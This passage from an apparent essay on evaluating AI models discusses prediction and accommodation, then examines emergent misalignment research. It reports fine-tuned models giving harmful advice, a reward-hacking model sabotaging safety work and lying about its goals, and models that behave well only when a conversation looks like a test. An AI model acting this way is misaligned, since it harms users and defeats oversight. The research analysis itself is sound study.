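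But the scores are less informative than they look. For correct answers on unseen patches, the median score was 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.18 at k = 1,000 for the first hospital, and 0.10 and 0.19 for the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as further evidence that the second hospital's outputs are mostly accommodation. But under their theory, the first group consists purely of accommodations and the second is mixed, so a good measure of the difference should give the two groups different scores.

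This is probably because the score depends on the network's own representation. If the network learned to ignore staining, it will represent patches with different stains similarly. The low score would then result from the network having learned a rule that works in both hospitals, and would be weak evidence of how familiar the second hospital's patches were. A network could also learn to ignore something that matters. For example, a network that counts brackets may represent `)(` almost exactly as it represents `()`, so `)(` would get a low score even though it is the most informative string an evaluator could try.

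The protein result has a similar weakness. Each protein has one representation, an average over all its amino acids, so every gap in a protein gets the same score. The score can show that a protein resembles earlier ones, but not whether the pattern around a particular gap was familiar. The resemblance is unsurprising because most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones.

### Success under changed conditions

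If models never make pure predictions, predictivists can either hold that success gives a model only the weaker support that accommodation provides, or accept that a model may get strong support in some other way. Pizzochero and Ratti choose the second option. In their view, the network's success at the second hospital is good evidence that it depends on features of the cancer, because the patches there, besides being unseen, differ from the training data in ways that could have caused errors. Success on unseen patches from the first hospital is not good evidence of this, since a network that relied on that hospital's staining would do just as well there.

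We can test what a model has learned by comparing how likely a result is under each possible rule. Suppose a network has a 0.95 probability of scoring at least 0.9 at the first hospital, whether it learned the look of cancer in general or only its look under that hospital's stain. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so such a score favors neither rule. At the second hospital, suppose the probability of such a score is 0.8 under the general rule and 0.05 under the stain-bound one. A score of 0.94 there multiplies the odds in favor of the general rule by 16. This calculation doesn't require settling how much of the output was prediction.

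The result excludes only rules that would have failed at the second hospital. Both hospitals use the same two dyes, for instance, so a rule that depends on those dyes would have passed. Evaluators of commercial models often don't know the training data, so they can't tell whether they have changed the conditions at all.

Scientific realists have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues extended this argument to AI. In the latest version, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues that a model's predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also about something. Pizzochero and Ratti object that models almost never succeed if success means novel prediction in the strict sense. If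 success includes correct answers that are mostly accommodation, they argue, it is no miracle, because training selected the model to produce those answers.

That objection seems too strong, since training doesn't guarantee success at a hospital with different stains. A more serious limit of the argument is that success may show that a model has learned some regularity without showing which one.

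### Two ways to predict an orbit

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On unseen solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

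The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its outputs, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The network's nearly perfect predictions for new solar systems therefore did not show that it had learned the law behind the orbits.

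Fine-tuning changes a network, so this experiment is better evidence about how the network extends what it has learned to a new task than about how it predicted orbits before fine-tuning. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of networks trained on a simpler version of the problem, varying how many past positions a network could use. When a network could use 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse (R² of 0.998) more precisely than the force (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, its activity encoded the force (about 0.999) more precisely than the ellipse (about 0.9).

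Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, because it appears to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue the curve, and they call the second kind Newtonian. Both can predict ordinary orbits, but the Keplerian networks were more accurate over long stretches. An evaluator who judged the networks by accuracy on such orbits would therefore prefer the ones that had not learned the force.

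The researchers speculate that only a Newtonian network would work in situations very different from its training data. A test could give the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit. A network that uses only the last two positions should predict the new path correctly soon after the push. A network that fits a single ellipse to 100 positions should predict the wrong path when some of those positions are from before the push and some are from after it.

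### Would general relativity pass?

If an output is an accommodation whenever its input contains familiar patterns, many famous predictions in physics may be accommodations too. General relativity implied that the Sun bends starlight, but the data available to Einstein already contained patterns due to gravity. Pizzochero and Ratti consider this objection and reply that physicists' choice of theory is also constrained by principles that do not come from the data they are fitting. Their examples are the equivalence principle, which treats the effects of gravity and acceleration as locally the same, and general covariance, which requires equations to keep their form in every coordinate system. They argue that the constraints on a machine learning model are generic, so nearly everything it implies about a new input comes from its training data.

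The history of physics gives this reply only partial support. The equivalence principle rests on the equality of two kinds of mass, one that resists acceleration and one that responds to gravity. According to the *Editorial for the Special Issue 100 Years of Chronogeometrodynamics* (2015), Newton had tested this equality with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and by 1907 the Eötvös experiment had confirmed it to five parts in a hundred million. Pizzochero and Ratti could answer that these measurements are separate from the data on starlight. But when developers pre-train a language model on one dataset and fine-tune it on another, the model also begins fine-tuning with something that did not come from the second dataset.

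General covariance is an even weaker example, because Einstein could not have predicted from it alone how far starlight bends. In 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that with enough ingenuity one can write any theory of space and time in a generally covariant form, so the requirement excludes nothing. Norton, in *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection*, agrees, as long as physicists are free to reformulate the theory as they like. He adds that the requirement can have content when combined with other restrictions, such as simplicity, and that covariance does express something physical once a theory's form and interpretation are fixed.

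In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle alone to calculate that light grazing the Sun should bend by 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915 he used the full theory of general relativity and got twice that figure. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, explains that the other half comes from the curvature of space, and that the size of this effect differs between theories of gravity.

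Generic constraints can also affect what a network learns more than the reply implies. A limit on how many past positions a network can use is not specific to gravity, yet in the experiment by Liu and colleagues it determined whether the network encoded forces or ellipses. However, they tried a limit of two because they knew that Newton's equations need only the last two positions, so knowledge of physics entered through the network's design. The difference between a theory and a trained model therefore looks like one of degree.

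Regardless of this dispute, the starlight measurement was valuable because it could distinguish between theories of gravity. According to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019), the available theories implied three amounts of bending: none, half of general relativity's value, or the full value. During the 1919 eclipse, one British team measured 1.60 arcseconds and another 1.98. Both results were much closer to general relativity's 1.75 than to 0.875 or zero. Another measurement of an ordinary falling stone would have fitted all of these theories.

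### Goodman's riddle

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general this problem is. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and if the date is still in the future, every one is also grue. As described in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after the date, and everybody expects green.

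*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives Goodman's response to the obvious answer, that "green" is simpler. He argued that simplicity depends on the language we use. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it, then for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the complicated word, since it means grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long used it. W. V. Quine later suggested that evolution had shaped people to notice properties like green because noticing them helped their ancestors survive.

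Under both claims about emeralds, any emerald examined before the date is certain to be green, so each new emerald has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Multiplying the ratios for a million emeralds still gives 1. Similarly, the equal-count and nesting rules agree on ordinary test strings, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by trying more of those strings. Only inputs on which the rules disagree can distinguish them.

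Evaluators can test a network on `)(` today, while someone examining emeralds has to wait for the date to pass. But one such test doesn't exclude every rival rule. A network that answers yes to `)(` may follow the equal-count rule, or it may compare counts in strings of up to 100 brackets and check nesting in longer ones. For any finite set of tests, someone can invent another rule that agrees with all the results. Evaluators can use tests to choose between the rules they have listed, but they have to give the others low prior probabilities from the start.

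People usually consider rules that seem as unnatural as "grue" unlikely, which is risky with neural networks. Buckner describes how many images altered to fool one image network also fooled others, and even produced the same wrong labels, though researchers had expected each alteration to work only on the network it was made for. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images, and the networks did well on new, natural photographs. When the researchers removed the features responsible from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

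These results suggest that the networks were using features that people can't see but that do help identify objects. A rule based on such features would look like "grue" to a person, but it may be one of the easiest rules for a network to learn. An evaluator who lists only the rules that seem natural may therefore leave out the one the network follows.

The problem is harder still if a rule depends on whether the conversation looks like a test. Suppose one model always refuses dangerous requests, and another refuses them only when the conversation looks like an evaluation. They behave identically in every conversation that looks like an evaluation, so more tests of that kind have a likelihood ratio of 1, however varied their subjects. The evaluator needs conversations that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence other than its answers.

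### Behavior with no correct answer

The definitions Pizzochero and Ratti use apply only to correct outputs. This makes sense if the question is whether a model can help scientists make discoveries, but it leaves out much of what matters for alignment. When a model gives a user malicious advice, the advice matches no correct answer, so by these definitions it is neither a prediction nor an accommodation.

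A wrong or harmful output can be just as systematic as a correct one, so the advice could reflect what the model learned even if an evaluator treats it as an error. Tülu 3's answer about Franklin was wrong even though the question closely resembled its training examples, and the error followed from a rule that fitted those examples. Errors in the tissue experiment tended to lie farther from the training data, which could suggest that errors happen where the learned patterns no longer apply, but the Franklin error does not fit that explanation. Whether distance from the training data helps to forecast misaligned behavior is a separate empirical question.

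For alignment, evaluators should therefore check whether the model's behavior matches a stated hypothesis about what it learned, rather than whether the behavior is correct. As with any other hypothesis, the behavior was predicted if it is use-novel, meaning that it wasn't used to construct the hypothesis, and accommodated if it was used. This applies whether the output is true, false, kind or cruel.

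Pizzochero and Ratti ask whether a model has captured something about the world, such as the look of cancer, while an evaluator asks whether a claim about the model is right. Suppose an evaluator claims that a network depends on one hospital's stain, and the network then fails on another hospital's patches. The network has misidentified the cancer, but its failure supports the evaluator's claim, from which it could be predicted.

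Vafa and colleagues developed a method in which they fine-tune a model on many small artificial datasets and examine how it extends each one to new inputs. They check whether the model gives matching answers to inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and distinguishes inputs that the hypothesis treats as different. They don't score accuracy, because several extensions may be legitimate.

Researchers tested networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. These networks usually proposed legal moves. If such a network had learned to track the board, it should give matching answers to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, one trained network scored 0.70 and the same kind of network without that training scored 0.71. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often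 wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks seem to have grouped positions by their legal moves rather than tracked the whole board. Counting how often they proposed legal moves could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

The same approach could test the explanation of Tülu 3's denials without fine-tuning the model again. An evaluator could ask "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" and a question of the same form with a false premise, then reword both questions. If the model denies any premise in a certain form, true or false, it should deny both premises in the original wording, and rewording should remove many of its denials of true premises. If it denies Franklin's invention in every wording, it may have the fact wrong.

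## What did the surprise of emergent misalignment show?

The experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name resembles the hypothetical bad-code example above. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers never mentioned them.

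After this training, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Evans told 80,000 Hours that when the model was asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and gave a reason for each. But the same model could answer a question harmfully one time and helpfully the next, and models trained on the same data differed in how often they misbehaved.

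Betley's team had checked their data for hidden causes like the malicious conversations in the invented example. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, they removed comments from the code, inspected variable names and searched for words related to security. The word "payload" remained in five places, always as part of a function call. A model that only copied this training data would have been unlikely to tell anyone to hurt themselves.

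### What the controls ruled out

This result counts against the hypothesis that the model learned only a narrow habit of writing bad code, but it leaves several others open. Any further training on code might weaken a model's earlier safety training, or insecure code in particular might do so. Or the model might have learned from the bad faith of an assistant that hides flaws from a trusting user.

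The team made two more datasets to separate these explanations. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original study.

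| Training data | If any code causes harm | If insecure code causes harm | If bad faith causes harm | Observed answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, not requested | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Secure code | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Insecure code, requested for a class | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmless |

All three explanations imply the surprising result, so it doesn't help to choose between them, but the controls do. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and each control result has a 90% probability under an explanation that implies it and 10% under one that implies the opposite. After the two controls, the bad-faith explanation has a probability of 89%, the insecure-code explanation 10% and the any-code explanation 1%.

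The class control contains the same code, so it also addresses the possibility that something in the code's vocabulary caused the misalignment. In another experiment, the team trained models on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and these models also became misaligned. When a referee asked for controls, the team trained models on sequences that GPT-4o had written with benign instructions or no special instructions. Neither set caused misalignment.

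A later test complicated the result of the class control. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley and Evans, tested whether the class-trained models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. They put each test question inside a message from a user preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the class data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording and almost never with ordinary wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a similar effect with a one-line instruction that mentioned a cybersecurity class. It also reports that class-trained models still wrote insecure code about as often as the original misaligned models.

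If a legitimate request simply removed the bad faith, class-like wording should have been harmless. In GPT-4.1, the legitimate request seems instead to have limited the situations in which the model misbehaves. But in GPT-4o, where the team first reported the effect, the same wording produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. The original control result therefore holds up fairly well for GPT-4o, but that control alone is not enough to support a general claim that models infer an assistant's intentions.

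### What the survey measured

Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers to rate a list of possible results that included the real ones. The researchers did not know that the team already had a surprising result. Evans calls this "a little survey", whereas *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a pre-registered survey of experts". Both descriptions can be true, because the first is about the survey's size and the second its procedure.

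The survey mixed the real results with other possibilities. If respondents had been told the result and then asked whether it was surprising, they might have overestimated or underestimated how much they would have expected it. The list also meant that they didn't have to think of emergent misalignment themselves, so those who didn't expect it had at least considered the possibility.

Pre-registration helps somewhat, but it can't make a small group representative. Suppose 10% of the field would have expected the result. A random sample of ten researchers would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A sample chosen through personal contacts could miss them more often. The ratings may also depend on how plausible the other results on the list looked.

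Evans knows of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization, which suggests that the surprise did not come only from failing to read the literature. But even a large survey would not show whether respondents were surprised because their views made the result improbable or because they had overlooked what their views implied.

### The referees' dispute

The *Nature* referees disagreed about how surprising the study was. Referee 1 found the generalization from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", and thought it showed that alignment is more fragile than people had believed. This referee was also struck by the class control, which suggested that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motives that would lead a model to give an answer, and then strengthens them.

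Referee 2 accepted that the observation was original but doubted that it mattered much. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported that whether a model refuses a request depends on a single direction in its internal activity, a pattern that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Referee 2 argued that, if so, it is no surprise that training on a narrow dataset can undo refusal everywhere.

The authors replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, while their model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. They had also trained a "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests and reported that it behaved very differently. Their distinction seems right. A model that has lost only its ability to refuse should help someone plan a burglary when asked, but that loss gives us no reason to expect it to suggest one to a person who says they are bored.

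Later evidence also suggests that loss of refusal did not cause the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice until it gave misaligned answers to harmless questions. They then tried a standard set of harmful requests, where a loss of refusal should have been easiest to see, and found no strong sign of misalignment.

Referee 2 may also have found the result more predictable because they already knew it. The surveyed researchers could have read the same 2024 paper, but they did not expect emergent misalignment.

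Some of Referee 2's other objections were stronger. Every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions at a rate of about 3% or less. The referee thought this was too weak to show that models had learned misaligned personas, and asked whether the effect was a general feature of language models, a quirk of code or an artifact of one dataset. The referee also suggested that the class-trained models might be responding to benign wording rather than to the absence of deception. Dubiński and colleagues later confirmed that wording matters, although they found that class-like wording brought misalignment back rather than suppressing it.

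The researchers answered the point about rates with results for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions much more often than GPT-4o did. They also found the effect at a lower sampling temperature. They thought the exact rate was not very important, because a model that occasionally tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem. That is a good answer if the question is whether the model is safe. But to find out which rule a model learned, evaluators need to know how often it misbehaves and on which questions.

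### Questions and graders

The original study used eight selected questions and 48 pre-registered ones. A reader commenting on a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), compared GPT-4o's results on the two sets. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions but only 5.7% of the time on the pre-registered ones. This drop is normal if people choose questions partly because the effect looked strong on them.

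The jailbroken model scored 5.2% on the pre-registered questions, almost the same as the insecure-code model. On that evidence alone, training on insecure code might only have removed the model's safeguards.

Models with similar average scores can still behave differently, though. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment, but its bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It showed no general misalignment until the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in whether they were, for example, deceptive or abusive. The jailbroken and insecure-code models may also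 differ in this way, which a single percentage can't show.

Other critics have looked at the grading. In most of these studies, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Domingues and colleagues, graded the same answers with different judges and thresholds and got substantially different rates of misalignment. They also found that the usual method does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

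*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), a student project at Georgia Tech, gives examples of such mistakes. The students fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets, including fiction and database queries, and the standard judge classified some of its answers as misaligned. The students read these answers and found that some were stories or database code given in reply to serious questions. In another answer, the model wrongly told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

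The students proposed counting only answers that show a general change in character. They would exclude bad advice on the subject of the training data, as well as other answers that bring in that subject or the data's style. The rates fell when they gave the judge these instructions.

One of the original study's authors replied that the judge had been adjusted for GPT-4o and checked by hand. For example, it set aside answers that were irrelevant code. The author agreed that the problem is serious for comparing how misaligned different models are, but thought it mattered less for showing that the effect exists, since people can read the answers and find clear cases.

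The larger test by Domingues and colleagues supports this distinction. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and measured loss of ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so individual figures may be unreliable. But the contrast with the controls is hard to attribute to grading errors, because a judge that mistakes odd answers for malicious ones should sometimes make the same mistake with the controls.

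### The effect with other data and models

Turner and colleagues set out to produce the effect more clearly in openly available models. The most misaligned open model in the original study was a version of Qwen specialized for code, which gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Training on insecure code did not misalign the ordinary chat version of Qwen at all.

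Three new datasets, written with GPT-4o, paired harmless questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. After training on these, the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. For the model trained on sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport.

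The effect appeared in all nine models tested, from three families and with as few as half a billion weights. Training all of a model's weights produced it, and so did leaving those weights unchanged and training only one very small set of added weights. These results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is specific to code, GPT-4o or one training method.

The results with the new datasets also weaken the authors' defense of the word "emergent". When Referee 2 objected to the word, the authors cited a common definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Small models trained on the new datasets also became misaligned, though larger ones tended to be somewhat worse.

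It is less clear why bad advice works so much better than bad code. Evans suggests that a weaker model may not recognize what makes the insecure code wrong, which includes the flaw itself and the fact that the user did not ask for it and may be fooled. Bad medical advice is presumably easier to recognize as harmful. The reader who compared the question sets suggested that bad advice works better because it is more like the test questions, which mostly ask for advice or opinions.

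Turner and colleagues replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to telling someone to start a pyramid scheme is still a large step. Both sides are partly right. The advice datasets show that misalignment spreads easily from one subject to another, but only the code experiments show it spreading from one kind of task to another, and the rates of misalignment in those experiments are usually lower.

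Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison between good and bad data on a larger scale. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They used 44 of the original study's test prompts with a stricter grader. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

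This repeats the secure-code control in subjects the original paper did not cover. The hypothesis that harmful answers on any subject cause the effect correctly predicted the results, but the hypothesis that the cause is something peculiar to code did not.

How bad the training answers need to be to cause misalignment remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Turner and colleagues got much more misalignment from plainly terrible medical advice, such as to eat a rusty nail, than from merely incorrect advice. The difference may come partly from grading, since Wang and colleagues excluded absurd or satirical answers, which were more common after training on obvious errors.

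Training on good answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people wrote on a question-and-answer website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. Language models generated most other datasets in this field, so controls trained on those datasets may show less misalignment than controls trained on human writing.

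In the earlier experiments, models learned from text that another model had written under instructions to be wrong. That text might have carried other traits of a misbehaving model along with the errors. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which avoids this problem because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it too became broadly misaligned, so copying another model's text can't be the whole explanation.

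### Why training finds the broad rule

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by giving bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues investigated why training tends to produce the general version. They first showed that models can learn the narrow task without the broad misalignment if the training objective includes a KL divergence term, which penalizes differences between two sets of probabilities.

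The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, and small changes to the model disrupted it less. Because the narrow solution exists, the data do not force a model to become broadly misaligned, but these results show that ordinary training favors that outcome.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without using a special penalty. They trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. No run produced a model that fit the training data similarly well or better and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but the test is modest because all the runs may have been converging on the same solution.

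Soligo and colleagues also reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed the same internal direction for misalignment. But Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) found almost no similarity between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice, so the broad rule may differ between datasets.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then tested each by artificially strengthening it.

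The researchers named the most effective feature "toxic persona" because it normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a misaligned persona that the model learned during pre-training.

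A search through so many features would certainly find some that were more active in misaligned models by chance. The intervention is better evidence, because adjusting a feature that was only correlated with misalignment should not both increase and reduce it. The intervention also worked in models trained on different subjects. But several other features, many connected with sarcasm, had similar effects, and no single feature reproduced the full mixture of behaviors in any of the fine-tuned models. The feature seems to be one cause of the behavior rather than a complete description of the rule.

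Internal measurements can also mislead. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden shift in the added weights. Rao and colleagues tracked this shift and found that it did not consistently match changes in behavior.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Wang and colleagues reported two encouraging results. When they mixed secure and insecure code, misalignment appeared only when at least about 75% of the examples were insecure. They could also realign a misaligned model with roughly 120 examples of secure code.

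Dubiński and colleagues found much more misalignment when they changed the test. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to write its answers inside a code template like those in the training data, 22.3% were misaligned. The model had learned a rule that depended on the format, and the standard questions did not reveal it.

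Training the insecure-code model on 10,000 further examples of helpful conversation re-aligned it more thoroughly, but not completely. It almost always passed the standard test, but with the code template it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

Rao and colleagues found another problem with rapid re-alignment. In an early experiment, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to re-align a misaligned model, which was then hard to misalign again. They later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid re-alignment disappeared. Without that check, they might have concluded that the model had regained good values when it had partly responded to the length of the answers.

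### Cheating in realistic training

Referee 2 had complained that developers would not normally train a commercial model on insecure code. In his interview, Evans described a more realistic case that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied at Anthropic. They gave a Claude model coding tasks like those Anthropic uses in ordinary training. Some of the tasks had loopholes that let the model earn a high score without doing the work. Exploiting such loopholes is called reward hacking.

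As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was reward and that people would not like to hear this, then replied that it wanted to be helpful.

Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So whether reward hacking causes "broad" misalignment may depend on which behaviors the test includes, as well as on the model's training.

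MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried something like the class control. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed substantially reduced the wider misalignment. This changed the apparent meaning of the cheating without changing the cheating itself. It is valuable that the two results agree, because the experiments used different models, tasks and training methods.

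### The surprise and the learned rule

The malicious advice would have been evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o had learned only a narrow habit, even if every researcher in the survey had expected that advice. Similarly, if GPT-4o had given malicious advice after learning to write insecure code that users requested for a class, that would have been strong evidence against the bad-faith explanation, whatever anyone had expected.

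The controls and replications are therefore much better evidence than the surprise about what rule the model learned. They support the claim that training on harmful answers can teach a model to be harmful on other subjects, and that the apparent reason for those answers affects how far the harmful behavior spreads. But the model's behavior can depend on details as small as the format of the answer, so the results do not support the claim that it becomes evil everywhere.

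The replications are also less independent than their number suggests. Many use the original eight questions and similar graders, and most train on harmful answers that a language model wrote. Repeated experiments could all miss an error in those shared materials. The most informative replications made an important change, such as replacing written answers with a reward or adding a code template to the test.

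The surprise showed that at least some experts had inaccurate expectations about fine-tuning, and it gave researchers a reason to run the experiments that followed.

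## Can an explanation given afterwards gain support from the surprise?

After Betley's team reported emergent misalignment, some people said that a theory they already held explained it, and others said they had expected it all along. An explanation that comes after the result can still be right, as general relativity's account of Mercury's orbit was. But people can easily adjust a theory to fit a known result without noticing. Four questions help to tell whether they have:

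- Did anyone state the theory before the result?
- Did the theory exclude the narrow outcome, in which the model writes bad code and otherwise behaves as before?
- Did the result fix one of the theory's free parameters? If so, on Worrall's account, it supports only the fitted version.
- Has anyone tested a further consequence of the theory?

### Models as simulators of characters

Simulator theory comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. A base model learns to continue text, most of which people wrote. According to the theory, it therefore learns to simulate people, fictional characters and whatever else the text describes, but has no goals of its own. *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, a January 2024 post that builds on the theory, compares the model to a stage and the characters to mechanical dolls on it. A model trained only on weather data would learn to simulate weather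 and would learn nothing about deceit.

The text so far determines which characters are probable. In an example from *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, a scientist, a doctor or a poet could be answering a question. The scientist would answer A or B, the doctor A or C, and the poet A or D. If the three characters are equally probable and each is equally likely to give either of its answers, the model answers A half the time and B, C and D a sixth of the time each.

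Fine-tuning changes which characters a model is likely to play by default. Training on helpful conversations favors helpful characters, though a range of them remains. Training on insecure code should favor characters who would write such code without being asked, and some of those would be malicious whatever the subject.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the same idea for AI assistants. They claim no originality and credit janus among others. In their account, pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over personas, and each later training example is evidence about one character, the Assistant. If an example pairs an input x with an output y, then

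P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Personas that would probably have answered y gain probability, and the others lose it.

An assistant that puts flaws in a trusting user's code is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic than competent and ethical, so this behavior raises the probability of the first three traits. An assistant that writes flawed code because the user asked for it is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

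*The persona selection model* also notes that, under the theory, the Assistant may differ between contexts, the simulation may be poor, and personas may not explain everything an AI system does.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans gave a similar explanation a few months after the original study. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. He added that malice limited to coding would fit the data equally well, but that no training example discourages general malice.

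### Did anyone derive the result beforehand?

The central idea of both theories had been published by 2022, more than two years before the experiment. The current persona selection model appeared in 2026, a year after the experiment, and one of its authors has said in an online discussion that emergent misalignment was part of the reason for believing it. The result can therefore be use-novel for the 2022 idea, but not for the 2026 version.

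A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, argues that emergent misalignment and several related results strongly support simulator theory. Its writer, who also wrote *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, had heard from Betley and another collaborator that they knew the theory but had not used it to choose their experiments. The essay argues that this makes the evidence more convincing, and compares the team to naturalists who had read Darwin, were not much influenced by him, and still came back with evidence for evolution.

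The essay's argument is about how the experimenters chose their experiments. It sounds like a claim of use-novelty, but use-novelty depends on how someone built the theory. Nobody could have used a 2025 result to write a 2022 post, and that would be true even if Betley's team had been followers of janus.

The team's independence matters for other reasons. People who want to confirm a theory may test it only where they expect it to succeed, and may distort the data, as Dellsén warns. Betley's team had no such motive. But the essay's writer picked four of the group's papers as relevant to the theory, and four more from AI companies. To judge how well the theory does on an unbiased sample, a reader would need to know how many of the group's other surprising results it fails to explain.

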